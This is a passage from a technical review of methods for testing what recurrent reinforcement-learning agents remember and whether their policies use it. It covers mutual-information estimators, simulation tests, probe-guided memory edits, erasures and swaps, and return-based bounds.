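Measuring information about the relevant and irrelevant variables separately is more informative than measuring only the total. Lambrechts and colleagues added either one or four of their randomly drifting variables to the T-Maze of length 50 and to Mountain Hike. As training progressed, the GRU's information about the relevant part of the belief rose and its information about the irrelevant part fell. In the T-Maze, both trends continued long after the policy had become optimal. A network that merely became better at remembering its inputs would have gained information about both parts, so the divergence is good evidence that learning to estimate the return makes the memory selective.

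But the selection was incomplete. With four irrelevant variables in the T-Maze, the GRU still had more information about them than about the relevant part, because four drifting variables have high entropy. Lambrechts (2023) summarised the finding too strongly in a later talk, *Learning to Remember the Past by Learning to Predict the Future*, by saying that the network does not encode the irrelevant belief. The BRC was an exception in the T-Maze. Its information about the irrelevant variables did not fall even when only one was added. With four, its information about the relevant part did not rise and its return stayed low. The LSTM also did not reach a near-optimal return with four.

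### What the correlations leave open

Lambrechts and colleagues conclude that a recurrent architecture's ability to reproduce the belief "conditions the performance" of its policy. The correlations don't establish this causal claim, because training both raises the return and changes the memory, and any two quantities that rise during training are correlated. Measurements from the same run are also similar, so the four runs per cell provide far fewer independent cases than the graph has points. A stronger test would compare networks trained for the same length of time, or directly increase the memory's information about the belief and see whether the return rises. The paper proposes a version of the second test, using MINE's estimate as an additional training objective, but leaves it to future work.

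The agent's behaviour also affects the measurement. An agent that never left the start of the T-Maze would have only two possible beliefs, so even a perfect memory could hold at most one bit of information about them. Once the agent learns to walk to the junction, the belief takes on many more values, and the possible information rises even if the memory hasn't improved. The information also rose under a fully random policy, which largely rules out changes in behaviour as the explanation, because that policy generates the same distribution of histories throughout training. However, the experimenters ran this test only on the GRU.

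Even a perfect correlation would not show whether the policy uses the information, because the estimate does not involve the part of the network that selects actions.

### How reliable the estimates are

Belghazi and colleagues tested MINE on correlated Gaussian variables, whose mutual information can be calculated from a formula. MINE's estimates matched the true values for a single pair of variables and clearly outperformed an older method's for variables with 20 dimensions. They also proved that the estimate converges to the true value given enough data and a suitable network, and stated how many samples are enough for a given accuracy.

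McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, found an error in the proof of that sample size. The problem is the formula's second term, an average of exponentials over mismatched pairs, which can depend mostly on very rare pairs with very high scores. An event with probability 1/N has at least a one in four chance of never occurring in N samples, so an estimate that allows for such unseen pairs cannot safely exceed ln N. More generally, the paper proves that any method that gives a high-confidence lower bound for every possible distribution will almost never report more than 2 ln N + 5 nats.

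This limit doesn't undermine the T-Maze results. Lambrechts and colleagues used 10,000 samples, so ln N is about 13.3 bits, which is twice the entropy of the belief in the shorter maze. The limit would become a serious obstacle for beliefs with dozens of bits of entropy.

Other weaknesses affect smaller quantities too. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) proved that the variance of MINE can grow exponentially with the true information. It also found that existing estimators violate basic rules, for instance that processing a variable cannot add information and that the information in independent pairs adds up. Because estimates can violate additivity, it is risky to compare the bits for one irrelevant variable with the bits for four. *MIST* (2025) trains a network to estimate mutual information from examples, but its estimator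 is still inconsistent on tests of both rules.

The result also depends on how well the scoring network trains. *CCMI* (2019) reports that this kind of estimation is very sensitive to the network's size, the batch size and the learning rate. The optimisation problem is non-convex, as *A Neural Network Algorithm for KL Divergence Estimation with Quantitative Error Bounds* (2025) notes, so training may stop short of the best T and give too low an estimate. Lambrechts and colleagues' formula for the final estimate averages over the same samples that trained the scoring network. If that network overfits, the estimate can exceed the true information, even though the underlying formula is a lower bound.

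In Mountain Hike, the true mutual information between the memory and the belief is unclear. The observations are continuous, so almost every history can leave a unique memory that determines the belief, and the mutual information can then be infinite. An estimate of four or five bits therefore reflects how much this scoring network could extract from these samples, and a rise during training may mean only that the information has become easier to extract.

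For tasks with few distinct beliefs, a classifier gives a safer estimate that involves no average of exponentials. McAllester and Stratos recommend writing mutual information as a difference of two entropies and estimating each from a log loss, although in general the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound. In the T-Maze, the experimenter can calculate H(B) exactly and needs to estimate only H(B | Z), the uncertainty about the belief that remains once the memory is known. A classifier that predicts the belief from the memory has an expected log loss of at least H(B | Z), so H(B) minus the held-out log loss is a lower bound on I(Z; B), up to sampling error.

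### Mapping the memory to the belief and back

A memory that stores the entire history determines the belief and so has the maximum mutual information with it. A memory that stores only the belief has the same mutual information. An experimenter can tell the two apart by testing whether the belief also determines the memory.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, based such a test on the idea of simulation in theoretical computer science. They treat both the network and the exact Bayesian agent as state machines. A state machine has a state, a rule that updates the state with each input, and a rule that produces an output. Machine M simulates machine N if some function φ translates the states of N into states of M so that, for every state s and input x,

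φ(updateN(s, x)) = updateM(φ(s), x)

outputN(s, x) = outputM(φ(s), x)

The first equation means that translating a state and then updating it gives the same result as updating it and then translating it. If each machine simulates the other, the two are computationally equivalent.

Real networks satisfy these equations only approximately, so the experimenter learns φ and measures its error. Both machines receive the same inputs, and an MLP learns to predict the states of one from the states of the other. The state dissimilarity is the mean squared error of these predictions on new episodes. To measure the output dissimilarity, the experimenter puts the translated state into the other machine and compares its predictions or rewards with those of the original. The experimenter then repeats the procedure in the opposite direction with a second MLP.

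Squared error makes clear what each direction can detect. If several memories correspond to one belief, the best prediction of the memory from the belief is their average, and the remaining error is their variance around it. No map can do better, however flexible it is. An agent that has listened ten times in the Tiger problem, for example, could have heard any of 1,024 sequences of reports, which lead to only 11 different beliefs. A memory of the full sequence can easily be converted into a belief, but a belief doesn't reveal which of its many sequences occurred. For four simple memories, the state dissimilarities would be as follows:

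| Memory in the Tiger problem | Memory to belief | Belief to memory |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | High | Low |
| Last report only | High | High |
| Full sequence of reports | Low | High |
| Left reports minus right reports | Low | Low |

An empty memory passes the test of predicting the memory from the belief, because it is constant and a constant is easy to predict. Comparing the agent's choices of door with the Bayesian agent's would reveal the problem, since an agent without a memory cannot match them.

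Mikulik and colleagues applied the test to 14 tasks in which each episode has new hidden parameters that an LSTM must infer. In ten tasks, the LSTM predicted the next observation, such as the next toss of a coin with unknown bias. In the other four, it chose repeatedly between two levers with unknown average payoffs. The exact belief in these tasks depends on a few numbers, such as counts of heads and tails. After training, the LSTMs behaved almost exactly like the Bayesian agents. The maps from memory to belief had low state and output dissimilarity, but the output dissimilarity of the maps from belief to memory was not always negligible.

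Mikulik and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the networks keep more information than they need. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave the Bayesian agent in the same state because both contain two heads and one tail, but they may leave an LSTM with two different memories. Nothing in the training penalises this. The states of untrained networks often mapped to the belief about as well as those of trained ones, which supports the explanation. Mikulik and colleagues suspect a "reservoir effect", in which almost every history takes a large random network through a different sequence of states.

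The results from belief to memory are harder to interpret because the experimenters reduced the LSTM's state before fitting the maps. The state had 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the lever tasks, while the belief had between two and four. The experimenters kept only as many principal components, the directions in which the state varied most, as the belief had numbers. These components captured 88% to 97% of the variance in the trained networks. When the experimenters wrote a translated belief back into the network, they set the remaining components to their average values. If the output layer relied on one of those low-variance components, the network would behave wrongly even if the belief completely determined its memory.

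### Agents with and without prediction modules

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) used the two-way test to compare agents trained in different ways. Each agent had a recurrent layer of 256 units, followed by a bottleneck layer of 4 to 16 units and a small policy network. The reward-only agent learned all its weights from reward. In the predictive agent, the bottleneck specified a probability distribution over a few latent variables, from which additional networks predicted the next observation and reward. A Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence penalty also discouraged this distribution from changing more than necessary at each step. Reward trained only this agent's policy network.

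The experiments covered six classes of task:

- a choice between two levers with fixed but unknown probabilities of paying out;
- a version in which those probabilities switch during the episode;
- the Tiger problem, with listening accuracy of 0.8 or 0.7;
- a Tiger problem in which the tiger changes sides with probability 0.1 at each step;
- an "oracle bandit", where one of ten levers pays 5 and the others pay 1, and an eleventh lever pays a small amount that reveals which lever is best;
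- a cart that must find a hidden goal at one end of a track from noisy information about its distance.

Both agents came close to the optimal return in most of these tasks, but only the predictive agent did so in the oracle bandit and the moving tiger with accuracy 0.7. In the oracle bandit, the reward-only agent learned to pull the oracle's lever first but did not consistently act on the information this revealed.

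The bottleneck layer's state dissimilarities, in hundredths, show where the agents differed. For tasks with several versions, the figures are for the version with equal levers or the more accurate listening.

| Task | Bottleneck to belief, reward-only | Bottleneck to belief, predictive | Belief to bottleneck, reward-only | Belief to bottleneck, predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed levers | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
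| Switching levers | 0.19 | 0.21 | 2.38 | 1.09 |
| Tiger | 0.08 | 0.31 | 8.04 | 2.92 |
| Moving tiger | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
| Oracle bandit | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |
| Cart | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

Kuo and colleagues conclude that the predictive agent's representations are consistently closer to the exact belief. The table supports this for the direction from belief to bottleneck. In the opposite direction, the reward-only agent did about as well or better in three of the six tasks. In those tasks, its bottleneck held about as much of the belief as the predictive agent's, or more, but it also made distinctions that the belief does not.

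The errors in mapping the belief to the bottleneck also depend on the scale of the bottleneck's activity, since doubling every value quadruples the squared error. Mikulik and colleagues rescaled the states before fitting their maps. Kuo and colleagues describe no such step, so part of the difference between the agents' errors could come from scale.

The recurrent layer, not the bottleneck, is the memory in the strict sense, because it carries information from one step to the next. For the fixed levers, the error in mapping the belief to the recurrent layer was 21.37 for the predictive agent and 11.43 for the reward-only agent. In the Tiger problem, the errors were 28.31 and 24.95. The predictive agent had a lower error than the reward-only agent on other tasks, such as the moving tiger, but its recurrent layer was always much further from the belief than its bottleneck was. Prediction therefore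 produced a compact summary for the policy without necessarily making the memory compact.

In the oracle bandit, mapping the reward-only agent's recurrent layer to the belief gave an error of 0.51, compared with 6.45 for its bottleneck. This suggests that much of the required information was in the memory but did not reach the policy in usable form, although the runs varied widely.

The recurrent layers of untrained agents mapped well to the belief, as in the earlier study, but failed the other parts of the test. Kuo and colleagues conclude that decoding alone cannot establish equivalence. They are right, although comparison with an untrained network, a standard control for probes, would expose the same problem.

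Two ablations tested which parts of the predictive agent were responsible for the match. Letting the reward train the encoder as well brought no consistent improvement. Removing the KL penalty usually made the match worse, and in the oracle bandit it raised the error from bottleneck to belief from 0.08 to 24.4. The paper attributes the improved representations largely to prediction, but the agent without the penalty was still learning to predict. The good match in that task seems to have come from prediction and compression together, but no ablation kept the penalty while removing the predictions. The width of the bottleneck mattered less. In the oracle bandit, bottlenecks of one or two units gave poor returns and matched the belief poorly, but any greater width up to 32 units gave a good match.

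### Whether a memory should be minimal

A summary is minimal for a purpose if it keeps only the distinctions that the purpose requires. An agent can control well without a minimal summary. Lambrechts defines a statistic of the history as sufficient for optimal control if the best policy that uses only the statistic earns as much reward as the best policy that uses the full history. An optimal agent's memory is therefore sufficient, no matter how much else it contains. In experiments, the LSTMs of Mikulik and colleagues and most of the reward-only agents of Kuo and colleagues behaved almost optimally with memories that were probably not minimal.

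A minimal memory could still make learning easier. If all the histories that lead to one belief produce the same memory, a policy that learns the right action after one of them has learned it for all of them. With a memory of the full sequence, the policy has to learn that the same action is right for hundreds of different vectors, and it may fail on sequences that were rare in training. To test for this advantage, Kuo and colleagues trained agents on the moving tiger with listening accuracy 0.7 and tested them, without further training, at 0.8. The predictive agent had an average return of −15.9 and the reward-only agent −25.6. In a second test, agents first learned oracle bandits in which the best lever was one of the first five, then faced bandits in which it was one of the other five. The predictive agent adapted faster.

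These results fit the argument but don't isolate the effect of minimality. The reward-only agent had fallen short of the optimal return in both original tasks, so it may have started the new tasks with a worse policy. A fair test would compare agents that had equal returns before the change. The Tiger result also doesn't show an exact belief carrying over. One report multiplies the odds by 2.3 when the accuracy is 0.7 and by 4 when it is 0.8, so an agent that kept its original update rule would be underconfident in the new task.

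The exact belief often contains more than the task requires. A T-Maze agent that remembers only the sign can act optimally, yet the two-way test would give it a high error from memory to belief. Equivalence with the belief is thus a stricter standard than sufficiency for control, and an agent can fail it by storing either more or less than the belief contains. The error from memory to belief matters more for judging whether a memory is adequate, provided that the experimenter leaves out the parts of the belief that the task does not need. A high error from belief to memory is a reason to test the agent on unfamiliar histories, but is not in itself a defect.

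A memory that discards distinctions can also be inadequate when the task changes. In the ordinary Tiger problem, a minimal memory keeps only the number of left reports minus the number of right reports. If the tiger begins to change sides with probability 0.1 between reports, recent reports should count for more. With a listening accuracy of 0.85, a report of "left" followed by one of "right" then gives a probability of about 0.62 that the tiger is on the right, compared with 0.5 in the ordinary problem. A new policy could learn to use the order of the reports only if the memory still holds it.

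## Testing whether the policy uses the information

An agent that always turns correctly at the end of a T-Maze must store the sign's direction in its memory, but a probe may be reading a copy that doesn't influence the turn. The experimenter can test this by changing the memory and checking whether the agent's later actions change to match the new belief.

### Why decodable information may play no part in action

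Often, nothing in training stops a network from keeping more information than it needs. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* trained networks to imitate an expert in a T-Maze whose first observation shows a cue and an irrelevant texture. When the cue had two possible values, most of the memories carried exactly one bit down the corridor, but several carried up to half a bit more. The expert's turn depends only on the cue, so the extra information could not have improved the imitation.

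A network can also use information for an output other than its choice of action. For example, a network that estimates its return uses position in the corridor for that estimate. A probe will find the position even if the part of the network that selects actions ignores it.

Information that the policy uses may not affect its actions until much later. Halfway down the corridor, the best action is to keep walking regardless of which way the sign pointed, so reversing the remembered direction should not change the agent's actions until it reaches the junction. The experimenter therefore has to let the episode continue before concluding that the policy ignores a variable.

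### Moving the memory along a probe's direction

Suppose a linear probe reads a quantity r from the memory m as r = w·m + c, where w is the probe's vector of weights. In the Tiger problem, r could be the log odds that the tiger is on the left. The smallest change to the memory that makes the probe output a new value r* is

Δ = (r* − r) w / ‖w‖²

The experimenter adds Δ to the memory and lets the agent continue. If the edit raises the belief from 0.85 to 0.97, an agent that uses the belief should stop listening and open the right-hand door. If the edit raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.85, the agent should still listen, because the best policy waits for a lead of two reports. But it should open the door after one more report of "left" instead of two. The second edit is a stricter test because the network has to combine the edited belief with new evidence.

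The usual comparison is a random change of the same length as Δ. It is easy to beat because a random vector in a memory with n units typically has only about 1/√n of its length along any given direction, or about 4% with 512 units. A more demanding comparison uses the difference between two real memories that agree on the variable, rescaled to the length of Δ.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied this kind of edit to a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For each square, their probes predicted whether the agent would step onto it again and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off it and in which direction. They then built levels with a short route and a long one. To make the agent take the long route, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the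 agent's memory at squares on the short route, and a vector for the desired direction at the start of the long route.

The edits to the network's last layer made the agent walk the long route in 98.8% of levels and push a box along it in 80.6%. Random vectors of similar length did so in 27.8% and 4.1%. The 27.8% is an average over five sets of random vectors, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points. Some random vectors evidently diverted the agent often, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can deter it.

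The probe's vectors did much better than that, and the plan the probes decoded afterwards also changed to the long route. However, Bush and colleagues repeated the "never" edit at every step, so the result does not show that the network would have kept the new plan without repeated edits. Sokoban is also fully visible, and the probes decoded a plan, so the experiment demonstrates the method but does not test a belief.

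### Erasing a decoded variable

An erasure removes whatever the probe reads and leaves the rest of the memory alone. For one direction w, and with m̄ for the average memory, the edit is

m ← m − [w·(m − m̄)] w / ‖w‖²

This sets the memory's component along w to its average value. Setting it to zero instead can introduce a false belief. For example, if a unit is 1 when the sign pointed north and 3 when it pointed south, 0 looks like an extreme case of north.

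After the erasure, an agent that uses the variable should act as if it had never learned it. In the T-Maze, it should still walk to the junction but turn correctly only half the time. In the Tiger problem, an agent that was one report away from opening a door should again need a lead of two reports for one side. If the T-Maze agent stalls in the corridor, the edit has damaged something else. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) lists two requirements from earlier work: an erasure should remove all of the target information and leave unrelated information intact.

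Removing one direction often doesn't erase the information completely. The experimenter can train a new probe on the edited memories, remove its direction as well, and repeat until no probe beats the baseline. The experimenter then compares the result with that of removing the same number of random directions. Erasing the entire memory shows how large the effect could be.

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, made these comparisons on a network that repeatedly updates two internal states, one more often than the other, while it solves a puzzle. On Sudoku, linear probes were about 88% accurate at detecting whether a cell broke a row, column or box rule. Removing the directions that the probes found had little effect, about the same as removing random ones. The network clearly used the slower state, however, because erasing all of it at every step lowered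 the accuracy of the filled cells by 19.3 percentage points, and replacing it with the state from another puzzle shifted the answers towards that puzzle.

The same study trained probes on mazes to detect whether the network's answer contained a valid path from start to goal. The probes were 95.7% accurate on the slower state and 92.1% accurate on the faster one. But from the fourth step onwards, replacing the faster state with one from another maze lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, while replacing the slower state had little effect until the final step. The probes' scores would therefore have been misleading about which state carried the route during the computation. This network sees the whole puzzle and outputs an answer, so it is not an agent acting on a belief, but the same mismatch could occur in an agent.

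### Swapping memories between two episodes

A swap replaces an agent's memory with values that the network produced in another episode. The T-Maze of Lambrechts and colleagues suits this test because the treasure's side never changes during an episode. Suppose two copies of an agent walk down a corridor of length 50, one after seeing a sign pointing north and the other after seeing a sign pointing south. After 25 moves, the experimenter exchanges their memories and leaves the agents and treasures where they are.

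The northern agent now has the southern agent's memory and sees the same featureless corridor. It should therefore walk the remaining 25 cells and turn south, away from its treasure. With Bakker's rewards, it gets −0.1 for this turn instead of 4. If the swap had merely destroyed the record of the sign, the agent would guess and average 1.95. A successful swap therefore makes the agent do worse than guessing, which is hard to explain as general damage.

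For an agent that normally turns correctly, the full swap has to work, because the sign can reach the junction only through the memory. It is a check on the experiment and a ceiling for narrower edits. Exchanging only the part of the memory that a probe associates with the sign is more informative:

| Change to the northern agent after 25 moves | Turn if the policy uses the decoded part | Turn if the decoded part is an unused copy |
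|---|---|---|
| Whole memory from the southern episode | South | South |
| Decoded part from the southern episode | South | North |
| Decoded part from another northern episode | North | North |
| Random change of equal size | North | North |

Exchanging memories from different steps tests whether the policy uses the agent's position. Suppose the northern agent receives the southern agent's memory from move 40. If it waits to see the junction before turning, it will still reach the junction and turn south. If it counts its steps instead, it will try to turn after ten more moves and hit the wall.

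In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran partial and full swaps on language models predicting sequences from hidden Markov models. In a hidden Markov model, an unseen state changes at random and produces a symbol at each step, as in a POMDP without actions or rewards. The exact belief about the state is easy to compute. Because the language models took no actions, the study tested whether the belief influences predictions, not decisions.

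The main experiments used Qwen-3-1.7B, a model with 28 layers. The researchers chose 1,024 pairs of histories for which the most probable hidden state differed. They ran the model on one history and used the other to change its activity vector at a single layer and position in three ways: replacing the whole vector, replacing only its leading principal components, and making the smallest change that gave the probe's output the other history's value. A swap succeeded if the model's most likely next symbol became the one implied by the other history's belief.

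All three methods could redirect the predictions. But they failed in the first three layers when the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, even though a linear probe decoded the belief there with high accuracy. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, a probe also decoded the belief well, yet even replacing the whole activity vector failed at every layer.

A full replacement can fail because later layers in a language model of this type can look back at its activity for earlier symbols, recover the original information, and bypass the edit. A recurrent agent cannot do this if the experimenter exchanges everything it carries from step to step. For an LSTM, that includes both the cell state and the output vector, and for a network with several recurrent layers, it includes the states of all of them.

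Dai and colleagues also found that whether a model uses decodable information depends on the task. In two settings, a prediction based on the latest symbol alone was highly decodable. Changing that prediction redirected the model almost as well as changing the belief when the latest symbol nearly identified the hidden state, but had essentially no effect when good prediction required evidence from many symbols.

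### Injecting a memory from a finished episode

An experimenter can also start an agent in a new episode with the memory from the end of an earlier episode in the same world. If the agent uses what it learned, it should skip the exploration it would otherwise need. The basic comparison is with an agent that starts with an empty memory. A comparison with an agent given memory from a different world helps separate knowledge of this world from a general readiness to act.

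Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, did this with an agent that navigates mazes of ten by ten cells and sees only the three-by-three patch around it. When the agent reaches the goal, it returns to the start but keeps its memory. Over several episodes it settles on a route, and its memory settles into a loop that repeats each time it walks that route.

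The researchers used canonical correlation analysis to find the directions in the memory that varied most closely with the shape of the agent's route. They then took a memory from the settled loop and injected it at the start of an episode, either intact or with some of these directions replaced by noise:

| Memory at the start | Most common time to settle on the best path |
|---|---|
| Empty | About 250 steps |
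| Intact memory from the settled loop | About 50 steps |
| Leading directions kept, the rest randomised | About 50 steps |
| Leading directions randomised, the rest kept | About 250 steps |

Randomising most of the memory in the third condition did no visible harm, so the loss of the advantage in the fourth was not a general reaction to noise. The leading directions held the information that saved the agent 200 steps, and the policy used it.

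That information may not have been a belief about the maze. The researchers chose the directions because they were related to the route, and an agent that had only memorised a sequence of moves could have produced the same four results. Blocking the remembered route with a new wall would help distinguish these possibilities, because an agent with a belief about the layout should switch to another route that its earlier observations support. The experiment also covered only one type of network and one training method.

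Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, transferred memories from one agent's network to another's. The agents sense only their own movement and must reach a given point in an unfamiliar virtual house. After the first agent reached the goal, a second agent started where the first had started, with the first agent's final memory. The second agent's path efficiency, a score that also counts failures, was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first.

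The memory accounts for about 13 points of that 22-point gain, since the second agent's result fell by that much, to about 72%, when its memory was empty. The other 9 or so must have come from something else, such as differences in training. A memory from an untrained network led along the same path was no better than an empty one, so the 13 points depended on what the first agent had learned to store.

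Because the second agent was trained to use such memories, it functions as an elaborate decoder. Its success shows that the memory holds useful spatial information, but not that the first agent's policy used it. To test the first agent directly, the researchers rebuilt its memory at every step from only the last k observations. With k = 1, the agent almost never reached the goal, and its performance kept improving until k was about 1,000. The policy therefore uses information from far back in the episode, although this test does not show what that information is.

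### Comparing actions under the same observation

Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, measures use without editing the memory. The experimenter gives the agent one of two early experiences, such as a sign pointing north or south, and later presents the same observation in both cases. Any difference between the agent's actions must then come from its memory. Galozy calls this behavioural dependency and measures it as

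d = Σₐ | P(a | o, first experience) − P(a | o, second experience) |

where o is the shared observation and the sum covers all actions. In the T-Maze, the shared observation is the junction. An agent that always turns correctly has d = 2, one that ignores the sign has d = 0, and one that turns correctly 75% of the time after either sign has d = 1.

Galozy also proves that an agent with a low d cannot do well in every situation. Suppose the two experiences call for different actions, V is the highest possible return, and a wrong choice lowers the return by at least D. If d is at most ε, then the expected return for the least favourable mix of the two cases is at most V − (D/2)(1 − ε). This bound is uninformative once ε reaches 1, although d can be as high as 2. It can be tightened to V − (D/2)(1 − ε/2), because probabilities sum to one and so no single action's probability can differ between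 the two cases by more than d/2. For the agent with d = 1, the resulting minimum loss is D/4, exactly what it loses by turning the wrong way a quarter of the time.

In one of Galozy's experiments, recurrent agents saw a cue, went through a delay with distractions, and then had to act on an observation that contained no information about the cue. They were first trained with both cues equally common until d exceeded 1.90. When training continued with one cue in 98% of episodes, d fell to an average of 1.37. The average distance between the memories for the two cues was then 2.05, compared with 2.81 after further training with a 60:40 split. The memories still differed considerably, so a probe might still have decoded the cue while the policy relied on it less.

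This test uses only memories the network actually produces, and the experimenter does not need access to them. However, two experiences can differ in several ways, and the experimenter cannot tell from d which difference the policy uses. The value of d also depends on the chosen observation. For example, in the middle of the T-Maze corridor, even a perfect agent has d = 0.

### When an edit gives the wrong answer

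A successful edit can be misleading if it puts the memory in a state that the network never produces on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) showed that many common interventions create such states. A departure from the network's usual states is harmless if it lies in directions that the rest of the network ignores, but it can also activate pathways that are dormant in normal operation.

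Suppose a T-Maze agent stores the sign only in a unit with no connection to its actions. A second unit is always zero in normal episodes, but any other value would determine which way the agent turns. Because the second unit never varies, the training data do not constrain the probe's weight on it, and that weight may be large. If it is, moving the memory along the probe's direction changes the second unit and redirects the agent. The experimenter would then wrongly conclude that the agent uses its record of the sign.

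Swapping whole memories avoids this problem, and swapping parts reduces it. In the example, the second unit is zero in every episode, so a swap leaves it at zero. Partial swaps can still combine values that never occur together. *Addressing divergent representations* proposes a training objective that keeps edited activity close to natural activity. The objective has worked only in a narrow set of simple settings, and it does not separate harmful departures from harmless ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that this separation is difficult because, in a real network, nobody knows in advance which edits succeed for the right reason.

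An edit may instead fail because the direction was poorly chosen. Tiwari and colleagues studied a language model told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split its internal activity into thousands of features and removed small groups. Removing features that aligned with a truth probe and to which the model's answer was sensitive changed 13% to 27% of answers, depending on the size of the group. Removing features that only aligned with the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Every output was still a valid answer, so the changes did not come from a general breakdown. Selecting features by their activity as well as their alignment raised the share of changed answers from 6.1% to 17.6%.

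A probe's weights can be a poor direction for editing the memory because they are chosen for prediction. Suppose one unit holds the sign plus some noise, and a second holds only the same noise. The best linear probe subtracts the second unit from the first, so half of any edit along its weights goes into a unit that has nothing to do with the sign. The difference between the average memory after a north sign and the average after a south sign points along the first unit alone, so it is worth trying when an edit along the probe's weights fails.

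A test can also miss that the policy uses information if the network stores that information redundantly. Suppose two units each hold +1 for north and −1 for south, and the agent turns according to their sum. After a north sign, erasing one unit leaves a sum of +1, and the agent still turns north. Reversing one unit gives a sum of zero, so the agent guesses. Only reversing both makes it turn south. Rodrigues and Kang found signs of such spread-out storage in their Sudoku network. Removing the 50 most active of a large set of learned features lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4.

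A recurrent network's own dynamics can also undo an edit to its memory. Li and colleagues added random noise to their agents' memories and found that in most environments the memories soon returned to their usual loop. A network with two copies of the sign could restore an erased copy from the other at its next update. When a narrow edit fails but a full swap works, the experimenter should repeat the edit at every step or make it at the junction, and enlarge the edited part of the memory until the agent's turn changes.

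## What high reward does and does not show about the memory

Measuring the return is the natural first test of an agent's memory because, unlike editing the memory, it requires neither access to the network nor some idea of where to look. If an agent scores well although it cannot see the whole state, its memory presumably holds what the task requires. This inference is sound when the return is close to the best possible and no policy without a memory could come close to it. A high return on a task that needs no memory is not evidence about the memory, and an agent with a low return may remember everything it needs but choose badly.

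### What a high return can prove

Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ALER*, prove a limit on how often an agent can succeed in tasks like the T-Maze. Suppose the junction has K branches, each equally likely to be correct, and nothing visible there shows which one is. If the memory can take M different values, the agent chooses correctly with probability at most M/K, because each value can point to only one branch. A memoryless agent has M = 1, so in the T-Maze, where K = 2, it turns correctly at most half the time. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time with 16 branches must have a memory with at least 15 different values at the junction.

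The bound gives the number of values but not what they stand for. In the mazes that Shchendrigin and colleagues built, markers called runes can change the meaning of the sign. An "Invert" rune, which appears in 80% of episodes, makes the opposite turn correct. An agent that remembers the sign but ignores the rune can therefore be right about 80% of the time by always turning the opposite way. In a version that also contained a rune without any effect, five LSTM agents averaged 78% on the same 100 test episodes, with almost no variation between them. This shortcut would produce exactly 78% if 78 of the episodes contained the Invert rune. The agents' success rate is far above the memoryless limit of 50%, so they must have remembered the sign, but it is not evidence that they remembered the rune.

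Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, extends this kind of argument to uncertain beliefs. Suppose an agent must bet on whether an event will happen. The event has a probability of at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after another that ends in the same observation. If the agent's memory is the same after both, it must bet the same way after both, so its success rate is lower than the best possible rate by an average fraction of at least 2γ/(1 + 2γ). In the Tiger problem, the reports left–left make it 97% likely that the tiger is on the left, and right–right–right–left make it 3% likely. An agent whose memory merged these histories would win half of its bets on the tiger's side instead of 97%, a relative shortfall of 48%. An agent whose average shortfall on such pairs is 1% can therefore merge at most about 2% of them.

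The theorem covers only the distinctions that the bets test. Beliefs of 0.85 and 0.97 call for the same bet, so even an agent that always bets correctly may not distinguish them in its memory. Nayebi proves that optimal answers to such bets do not generally determine the underlying probabilities, but that answers to bets against a series of lotteries with known odds can. The rewards in the Tiger problem provide some of this information, because with one action left, the best action changes when the belief passes 0.90.

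### Comparing the return with reference policies

A return is hard to interpret without knowing what other policies would earn. Suppose an agent in the Tiger problem has heard two reports and has one action left. The table gives the average reward of that action under four policies.

| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Random choice among the three actions | −30.3 |
| Best policy that uses only the newest report | −1 |
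| Best policy that uses both reports | +4.7 |
| Best policy that knows where the tiger is | +10 |

An agent that averages +3 must be using both reports. It earns 7 less than a policy given the tiger's location, but an agent with only the reports could recover at most 1.7 of this. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, call the other 5.3 irreducible regret and separate it from excess regret, which a better memory or better decisions could remove. Irreducible regret is zero whenever the same action is best in every state consistent with the history. For example, a T-Maze agent that does not know which way the sign pointed still loses nothing by taking the next step down the corridor.

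The memoryless policy is the more important comparison for a claim about memory. *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (2022) cites a maze in which the best memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy that uses the history. However, on 60% of the problems it tested, the best memoryless policy earned at least 80% of the return of the best history-based one.

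In larger tasks nobody can compute these policies, so experimenters train agents to stand in for them. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a memoryless agent as the floor and an agent with more information as the ceiling. In its version of Battleship, the basic agent sees only whether its last shot hit. A second agent sees a grid of all its past hits and misses, and a third also sees the ships. An agent with a good memory should match the second agent but may not be able to match the third. Tao and colleagues call a task "memory improvable" if there is a gap between the floor and the ceiling.

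Stand-ins introduce differences unrelated to information. In simulated walking tasks with some measurements hidden, recurrent agents often got higher returns than memoryless agents that saw everything. Since the memoryless agents already had the missing measurements, the recurrent agents' advantage must come from the architecture or the training. Tao and colleagues also found that the width of the network and the number of simulations run in parallel changed the returns. Giving the true state to the same recurrent network, with the same training, would be a cleaner comparison.

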